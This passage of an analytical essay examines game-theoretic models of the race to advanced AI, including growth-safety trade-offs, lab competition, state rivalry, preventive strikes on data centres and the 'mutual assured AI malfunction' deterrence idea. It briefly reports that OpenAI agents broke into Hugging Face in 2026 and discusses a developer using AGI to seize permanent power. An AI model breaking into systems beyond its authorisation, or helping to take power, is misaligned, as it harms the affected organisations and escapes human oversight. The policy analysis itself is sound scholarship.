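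Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise to keep the hazard below a ceiling while delaying development by no more than a year. In his scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling without any safety knowledge. Reducing it to the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months, even if all computing power goes to safety research. A year's delay makes 30 months available, so the regulator cannot keep the promise if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes.

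One workable plan is to spend a year on safety research alone and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power keeps growing during that year, so the company can then match the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The plan works only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

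These precise figures rest on guesses. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, along with its judgement that strict safety rules could cut the risk to about 40%. He worked out how productive safety research must be for both figures to hold, but nobody has measured that productivity. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' typical estimate of the risk of catastrophe is only 5 to 10%. *Agreements Have a Clock*, another 2026 paper, starts from the same 75%, so its results are not independent support.

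The reasoning in these models is more useful than their numbers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count hazards in much the same way as Gan but are much more favourable to speed, because in their main model safety comes from wealth, which faster growth brings sooner. In Gan's model, safety comes from months of research, and faster development leaves less time for it. Gan's assumption seems closer to the truth for AI in the next few years, since researchers have to understand a new model before any amount of money can make it safe. But AI itself might do much of the safety research, in which case faster progress could supply some of the knowledge needed to make AI safe.

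### Where politics enters

The Kuznets curve depends on a government that is able and willing to give up consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who weighs consumption against survival for society as a whole, and they admit that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of speed. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

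The Nunn-Lugar programme fits the idea that wealth buys safety, but it also needed a Congress willing to fund it and a Russian government able to do its part.

Instability can weaken this effect by shortening a government's horizon. Leaders who expect to lose power soon have less reason to give up consumption now for safety later. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this is like raising the planner's discount rate. With the values used in their simulation, raising that rate from 2% to 4% makes the planner accept a long-run hazard about 74% higher at the same level of technology. A government in the middle of a coup or civil war may also be unable to enforce safety rules, even if it cares about the future.

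Capture, in which a narrow group controls policy for its own benefit, would have a similar effect for a different reason. If the owners of AI companies received most of the gains and could block regulation, they would weigh their own profits against a danger to everyone. They would still have reason to avoid extinction, but not to pay for all the safety the public would want. The country as a whole could then become much richer without the hazard ever starting to fall.

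Fear of rivals can also keep a rich country from spending on safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one reader objected that states may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how much their citizens consume. Competing AI developers could face the same pressure.

Unrest caused by speed would also change the worked example. Suppose that doubling the pace from 1 to 2 strained governments enough to raise the yearly state hazard from 0.2% to 0.3%. The state part of X would then be 0.15 instead of 0.10, and total risk would be 29.5% instead of 25.9%. Doubling the pace would therefore increase total risk, although it made no difference in a stable world. The evidence from threshing machines and robots makes some political strain plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how much the hazard would rise.

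These models also leave out the permanent loss of freedom. In a footnote to his first draft, Aschenbrenner excludes an irreversible spread of authoritarian rule around the world because he was concerned with disasters that kill most people or make life almost worthless. If a permanent world dictatorship used its wealth to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, the hazard in his model would fall even though an existential catastrophe had already happened.

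## Speed against safety: models of the race to AGI

The growth models have a single decision-maker, but AI developers have rivals. In most models of this rivalry, more competitors make development both faster and more dangerous. The outcome in these models is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Such an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than an agreement would.

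### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

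Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

with full safety if the result is above 1. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

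The table gives the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk because teams can then tell when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level of only s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a closer race is more dangerous.

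More teams can lower the risk. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, a larger field makes it more likely that a very capable team wins, and such a team can do so without taking risks. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

This model does not establish that AI companies should hide their progress from each other. Its teams choose once and never negotiate, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder to achieve. The model also does not represent time, so it shows how competition affects how much care teams take but not how soon AI arrives.

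### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" when AGI arrives but delays its arrival.

They find that splitting the industry's resources among more firms (fragmentation) raises both total speed and the risk of doom given that AGI arrives, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. They also find that when the number of firms passes a critical market size, AGI's expected value to each firm turns from positive to negative, but the firms keep racing. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from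 a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

A made-up model, much simpler than theirs, gives the same pattern. Each of n firms spends a share x of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total spent on speed, and if it wins, its AGI causes doom with probability x. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if a rival does, and −1 if anyone's AGI causes doom. AGI arrives sooner when firms together spend more on speed, and firms value later payoffs less. In equilibrium

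(3n − 1)x² − (n − 1 − 4ρ)x − ρ = 0

where ρ is the firms' discount rate divided by the resources of one firm. Setting ρ = 0.1n splits a fixed pool equally, however many firms there are. The last column of the table gives every firm ten times as much.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of doom | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Risk of doom with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
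| 1 | 14.5% | +0.71 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 22.1% | +0.17 | 20.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | −0.13 | 28.4% |
| 10 | 29.1% | −0.22 | 30.8% |

The critical size here is three firms. With five, each firm expects to lose 0.13 when AGI arrives, but a firm that dropped out while the others continued would expect to lose 0.27. The critical size is lower if doom is worse. If a firm's loss from doom is D times its gain from winning, the critical size is 2 + 1/D, which is six firms when D is 0.25 and only slightly more than two when D is very large.

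The last column matches another of the paper's findings. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical size they reduce the risk of doom, and above it they increase the risk. In the made-up model this happens because resources shorten the wait. Firms that expect to gain from AGI then have less need to hurry and can move some of their budget to safety. Firms that expect to lose from it have a reason to hold back and postpone the loss, but when the wait is short, holding back gains them little time, so they try harder to win.

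Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. Dziuda also sees merit in a public AI project that puts safety first, which could encourage private firms to be more careful. Choosing among these policies would require knowing whether the industry is above or below the critical size, which nobody has measured.

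The model could also explain why AI leaders warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on it. A firm that would prefer a slower race can still be worse off if it slows down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days earlier. A firm might also ask for regulation because it expects the rules to hurt smaller rivals more, so a call for regulation does not prove that the firm would prefer a slower race.

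### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies when to deploy a dangerous AI. Two players each want to go first, and a catastrophe would ruin both, whoever caused it. The loss from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when each player compares going first with letting the other go first. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region".

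In an invented example of the cancellation, deployment has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 100. Otherwise, the first firm to deploy earns 10 and the other earns 2.

Going first: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

Going second: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 100 = −18.4

Both firms would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. But a firm that expects its rival to deploy gains 6.4 by deploying first. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the firm would do far worse whether or not it went first, but going first would still gain it 6.4. Tan therefore finds that the suicide region widens as the loss grows, because a larger loss strengthens society's case against deployment without changing a firm's incentive to pre-empt its rival.

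Tan concludes that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity, would not slow the race because the winner would still take everything. That is too pessimistic if a disaster changes what governments do. Tan's model does not include voters and legislators as players, and a frightening accident could lead them to change the payoffs. Companies sometimes slow down too. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

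Liability is one of Tan's two remedies. In the example, a penalty of more than 32 on whichever firm caused the catastrophe would remove the advantage of going first, because 0.2 × 32 = 6.4. But no court could collect damages after human extinction, so firms would have to pay beforehand, for instance through compulsory insurance priced by risk.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the runner-up earned nearly as much as the winner, neither would gain much by coming first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a version of this, in which firms promise in advance to give up part of any enormous profits from AI. When nobody has a clear lead, such a clause can in theory make the race fully safe and raise every firm's expected payoff. The clause helps firms most when the race is most dangerous. A firm with a clear lead may see less reason to sign.

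### What a month's delay is worth

The November 2026 paper by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds rivals to Gan's model of the last stretch of AI development, which takes 18 months at full speed. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for research on more capable models. It will accept another month of delay only if the month removes at least this much of the total hazard still to come:

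N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, so with three labs the benefit must be three times as large to persuade it. The second term is the business a lab can take from its rivals by arriving sooner, where κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain.

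With Gan's values for three labs, the threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. It is 5.0% for two labs and 10.6% for four. If all labs had to follow the same rule, the threshold would be only 0.25%, because they could not take business from each other and would take the whole danger into account.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Months | Risk of catastrophe |
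|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, if speed did not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These figures are less informative than they look. The 75% is again the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan chose κ, the strength of competition, so that three labs would use half their computing power for research. That choice sets the speed, so the model cannot test whether competition causes it. The common rule is close to a complete halt, and it does not account for what customers would lose by waiting. If the rule could delay AI by no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%.

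If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule would lower the risk to 3.8%. Gan attributes 44% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize in this case, compared with 65% when the starting risk is 75%. The rest comes from labs ignoring the danger they impose on each other. These shares are averages because they depend on which cause Gan removes first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Gan both find that adding competitors increases the danger, but in Gan's model each extra lab brings its own computers, while Bueno de Mesquita's team divides a fixed pool among more firms. In Gan's main version, the industry's hazard at any given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

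The models differ more on what one careful firm can achieve. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita's team, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, and everyone can gain. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, the rivals could even speed up in response to a little restraint.

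Requiring more safety work lowers the risk, but competition reduces some of the benefit. In Gan's model, when every lab must use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, labs move all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6%.

### When rivals wait for each other

Competition can also make firms slower to deploy AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, especially if their technologies are similar, but may also wait and let a rival take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. Waiting seems more likely for an AI product that might give bad medical advice than for one that could escape human control, since a firm learns nothing useful from a rival's mistake if the mistake kills everyone.

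Rivals can pause together without a treaty under some conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm exceeds the level that safety research has made safe. Equally capable firms both pause if they are only a little beyond that level, and both race if they are far beyond it. A likely reason is that firms lose little from a short wait for safety research to catch up, but too much from a long one. If so, a pause is easiest to arrange early, before the gap has grown.

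Such a pause also depends on what firms know about each other's capabilities. Gan cites a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong's team found the opposite. The results differ because firms that can respond to each other over time can use information to maintain an agreement as well as to decide when to take risks.

### Is the race between states a prisoner's dilemma?

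In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, applies this kind of game theory to the United States and China, much as Cold War strategists did to nuclear weapons. Another RAND report weighs the advantage of moving first against the risks of loss of control, misuse and war between great powers, and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

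Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous AGI is. Suppose a state values winning at 10, losing to a rival at 0, a mutual pause at 6 and doom at −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. These invented values give the following payoffs.

| What the two states do | Payoff if AGI has a 10% risk of doom | Payoff if the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 | 6 |
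| Only this state races | 8 | 4 |
| Only the rival races | −1 | −3 |
| Both race | 3.5 | 0.5 |

At a risk of 10%, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, in which the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it is at least 64% sure that the other will. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of 20%.

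The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues against the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma and quotes someone who holds that view. He or she argues that a country under nuclear attack can fire back, but a country that loses the race to AGI cannot build its own in time to retaliate, so mutual restraint would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50%. This is a serious argument against trusting a rival's promise, but it doesn't establish a fixed percentage, because the threshold depends on how bad it would be to lose and how good a mutual pause would be.

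The usual game also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom. The post notes that if a loser's misaligned AI could do so too, pausing might be the only equilibrium when the risk is high. If each state that races in the example adds its own independent risk, and that risk is above one in three, a state should pause even if its rival races, because joining the race would add more danger than the chance of winning is worth.

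*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that racing is not in a powerful state's own interest. They think supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect alternatives. In the table's terms, the first two objections imply a lower payoff from racing, and the third implies a higher payoff from not racing. The gain from winning would also be smaller if a rival might attack before the leader could use its advantage.

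China may not be racing the United States to AGI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, examines how far China is pursuing AGI, as opposed to useful but less capable systems. If China mainly wants the latter, an American rush to build AGI first could prompt China to race for it too. But American officials can't be certain of Chinese intentions, and a government that is behind has a reason to understate its ambitions.

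The prisoner's dilemma fits governments that think AGI is fairly safe and that a lead would be decisive, but it fits much less well if they believe many AI researchers' warnings about its dangers. Two governments may also disagree about the danger, in which case the more confident one could race even though the other would have paused.

### Fewer developers, more power

Most of these models imply that it is better to have few developers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita's team includes consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare. The danger these models consider is an AI disaster. They leave out the risk that a sole developer, or the government that controls it, might use a perfectly obedient AGI to take permanent power.

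The made-up model of one to ten firms can show how much this matters. Merging five firms into one lowers the risk of doom from 27.3% to 14.5%. Suppose that five competing firms would never let one of them seize power, but that a sole firm with a safe AGI would do so with probability q. The merger raises the total risk of existential catastrophe if

0.145 + 0.855q > 0.273, or q > 15%

Someone who thinks a permanent seizure of power is very unlikely should therefore favour the merger, while someone who puts the chance at one in four should oppose it, even if they agree about the danger of a race.

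A race can be slowed without reducing the number of competitors. A common limit on speed would do this, although companies that agreed on one might face questions under competition law. Sharing the prize would reduce the reward for haste and spread wealth more widely. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability research immediately, labs would slow to the pace set by a common limit, since no lab could get ahead and each would take the whole danger into account. In practice, labs would keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use the rest. Publication would also help people who want to misuse AI, a risk that Gan's model leaves out.

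### Checking the assumptions against what firms do

The most important assumption that can be checked is that coming first brings a large and lasting reward. Another RAND report offers a framework for judging when a temporary lead becomes a durable one. So far the best open-weight models have followed the leaders within months, which suggests that the reward for being first is smaller than the race models assume. When Gan makes an early arrival half as decisive, three labs take 29.4 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. But AGI might bring a much more durable lead than a good chatbot, especially if it speeds up its owner's research.

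The models also assume that speed takes resources from safety. But some safety research makes products more reliable and easier to sell, so competition could encourage it. Auditors with access to company accounts could check whether the share of computing power spent on safety falls when a strong rival appears. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. This fits the models' prediction, but a company might also move a threshold because it has learned that the original was badly chosen. Comparing the dates of these changes with those of rivals' releases would help to separate the two explanations.

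In most of these models, firms are identical and agree about the danger. Real developers disagree, and the one that thinks the risk is lowest has the least reason to slow down. A larger field is more likely to include someone recklessly optimistic, so the models may understate the danger of adding competitors. But they also leave out employees who resign, investors who fear lawsuits and governments that can step in. These give a firm reasons for caution however fast its rivals move, so omitting them may lead the models to overstate the danger.

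## Would a rival attack to stop an AI lead?

In the race models, a developer that fears losing can only put more into speed and less into safety. A state can also attack whoever is ahead. Such an attack is preventive if the state makes it because it expects its rival to be stronger later, even if the rival plans no attack of its own. A preventive attack by one nuclear power on another could start a war that might threaten humanity's survival.

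### Why a shift in power can cause war

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should nearly always be a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to reach one partly because they bluff about their strength and partly because of the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to share fairly later, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war for this reason even if neither side is hiding anything.

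An invented example shows how. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. Either can start a war, which costs each side 1, and the winner takes all of the prize that remains. One state is about to weaken. Its chance of victory is 50% now, so attacking now is worth

0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

If it waits, its rival can offer it at most this period's whole prize, plus whatever it could still extract next period by threatening war. Suppose its chance of victory drops to 10%. War would then be worth 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1, so the threat would be empty and the rival would have no reason to give it anything. Peace is worth at most 1, and the weakening state attacks. If its chance drops only to 48%, peace can offer

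1 + (0.48 × 9 − 1) = 4.32

and it waits.

Each state expects to get 4 from the war, so both would prefer an even split of the 10 available. But the rising state cannot commit to keep sharing with a neighbour that can no longer fight.

In the example, the weakening state breaks even between attacking and waiting when its chance of victory is about to drop to roughly 44%. The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the state's chance fell by five points every period until it reached 10%, it would never attack, because the rival could make up for each small loss as it happened. The same fall in a single step would lead to war. If war cost each side more than 4, however, the weakening state would keep the peace even if its chance of victory were about to fall to zero.

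### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American leaders knew that their monopoly would end, so they were in the position of the weakening state, and some people urged them to take advantage of the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the ability of any country other than a firm ally to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, called for a settlement with the Soviets before they had atomic weapons. He and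 Russell hoped that the threat of war would be enough to make the Soviets agree.

President Harry Truman never adopted the idea, partly for practical reasons. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

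Truman also objected to preventive war on moral grounds. In September 1950, when some officials and officers were again arguing for it, he publicly called it a weapon of dictators.

This outcome fits the bargaining example, since war would have been very destructive, victory was doubtful and the shift in power seemed several years away. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Truman thought a surprise attack was wrong. A single case is not enough to distinguish between the two, and it is of little help in estimating how often a state in this position would attack. But the monopoly does show that a state can decide against war even when it expects to lose an enormous military advantage and serious people recommend attacking.

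The Soviet Union is the closer parallel to a country that is behind in AI, because its rival, the United States, had the atomic bomb first. The Soviet Union also did not attack. It had no practical way to destroy the American bomb plants, so it relied on spies and its own bomb programme. A country that is behind in AI can also try to catch up, but it may be able to attack the leader's computers, and if it has nuclear weapons it can threaten much greater destruction.

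### What would tempt leaders to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. The RAND version of their work, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes, names four variables:

1. The size, speed and other features of the shift in power that leaders expect.
2. How well an attack or other preventive measure would work.
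3. What it would cost.
4. Whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway, including extreme demands from the rival once it is stronger.

An attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. In the invented example, the drop to 10% represents the decisive advantage, and the change is rapid because the drop happens before the two sides can adjust. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the army, a lagging state has time to catch up, so the pressure to attack is weaker.

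Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI already has the extra military power and has seen what the technology can do, while a state without it would be attacking a stronger opponent based on a forecast. But the United States lost its nuclear monopoly without going to war to preserve it.

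Some people in Washington are already discussing attacks by the country that leads in AI. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) recommends that the American government study how it could stop China from reaching AGI first, by means ranging from diplomacy and espionage to strikes on Chinese data centres. It also recommends that officials weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, said it would be reckless to bomb data centres over what they might do in future.

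Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that, given the RAND findings, telling political leaders how powerful AI could become may make them more careful but may also persuade them that a rival's project is worth bombing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same logic to argue against racing. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals that want to survive have a strong reason to stop the United States from building it, which makes the race dangerous.

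### Would the lead be decisive?

Fearon doubts the assumption, arguing that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this argument, a country that used AGI to become many times richer still could not safely invade one that has nuclear weapons.

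To escape retaliation, a state would need either to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and hitting them all together, which would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. As an illustration, if an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. The enemy can make this harder by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks or moving its launchers at random.

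Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities or send them to the enemy's ports in uncrewed submarines. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Rodriguez's interview with Nikita Lalwani and others gives a current example. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation, so it can still limit what the United States does on issues Russia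 cares about enough.

This is a strong argument against a permanent and total advantage, but a weaker one against a temporary advantage. Fearon accepts that AGI might disable an enemy's command networks for a while, and that restoring the threat of retaliation could involve a costly and risky arms build-up. How long that takes would depend on politics and organisation. If AI improved faster than armed forces could rebuild, the weaker state's deterrent would be in doubt for a time. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike would still be unlikely during that time. He is more concerned about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. His argument also applies only to states with well-hidden nuclear weapons, and he expects that AI could help an attacker seize less vital territory.

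Leaders may also believe in a decisive advantage that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. Fearon's reasoning can prevent a war only if governments accept it, and no government has yet had to decide in a crisis whether to accept it.

### Could a rival see it coming?

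A government would launch a preventive attack only if it believed that a rival was close to a dangerous lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, argues that China will track American AI development closely and that American companies probably can't keep its spies out. But it notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese sceptics are wrong, China might have all the relevant information and still not see the danger until late.

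Public information would not be enough, because companies also have models they have not released. Even a good intelligence service can be wrong by years, as the CIA was in 1949. Its error may have helped keep the peace, since Truman had less reason to hurry. Overestimating a rival's progress could cause an unnecessary war. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

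Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, infers from this that a faster and more open race might be safer. She argues in her chapter of the collection that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when no state knows what its rivals have, and that speed would shorten it. The bargaining example suggests instead that speed adds danger, because a faster shift leaves less time to make up for each loss of power. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on openness. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress, and a fast race in secret would combine a sudden shift of power with poor information about it. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the next chapter that speed is dangerous in itself, and warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

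### Would an attack work?

At least one government has already targeted data centres. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

Destroying a data centre might not stop the AI programme that relies on it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret effort to enrich uranium. An AI developer that lost a data centre would still have its researchers and methods, and probably copies of its model weights elsewhere. The attacker might gain only some months, which could matter in a close race, but it would have to strike again each time the leader recovered.

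A strike is most likely to work before the target finishes training its system, since afterwards the target can copy the weights and might use the AI to defend itself. But until training is finished, nobody knows how capable the system will be. A cautious government would want to wait for proof of that capability, and by then an attack might be useless.

The target can also make itself less vulnerable to attack. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spare capacity, so that no single site is essential. This costs money and takes time, but would deter an attack without threatening anybody.

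These points support Burdette and Demelash's view that an all-out preventive war over AI is unlikely. Covert sabotage is more likely, because it takes far fewer resources and a government can deny it.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose basing stability on that threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with espionage and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and bomb data centres if that failed. Since each state knows this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers can already do much of this, so they present MAIM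 partly as a description of the current situation. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, and *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) treats it as an analogue, but the two threats work differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a bid for dominance before it succeeds, so a state has to decide which training run counts as one. Civilian and military AI use the same chips and often the same models. Brundage thinks outward signs alone are unlikely to reveal what a data centre is doing, although special hardware and closer inspection might help. Elsewhere in the collection by Kreps and colleagues,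 Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would have to look deep into a rival's military and economic secrets to verify limits on AI.

Governments might refuse such inspections even if accepting them would be in their interest. The online essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that leaders may be very reluctant to give up sovereignty, out of national pride or fear of looking unpatriotic.

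A second problem is that covert sabotage is hard to deter by threatening to retaliate. Mueller notes that a large bombing raid would be obvious, but that a victim might not be able to prove who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination. The same uncertainty could lead a state to blame a rival for an ordinary software failure and hit back. If both sides are sabotaging each other regularly, a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, would begin with tensions already high.

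MAIM also depends on data centres being vulnerable. If the United States followed the RAND advice to disperse and harden them, its rivals would be less able to sabotage a bid for dominance. They might then have to give up on stopping it or threaten a larger attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) accept that trade-off in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI, whether or not it wins the race, by making its AI industry more resilient and improving its defences against AI-enabled weapons.

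*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a post in RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, argues more generally against relying on threats of war between the major powers to keep AI in check. It proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead.

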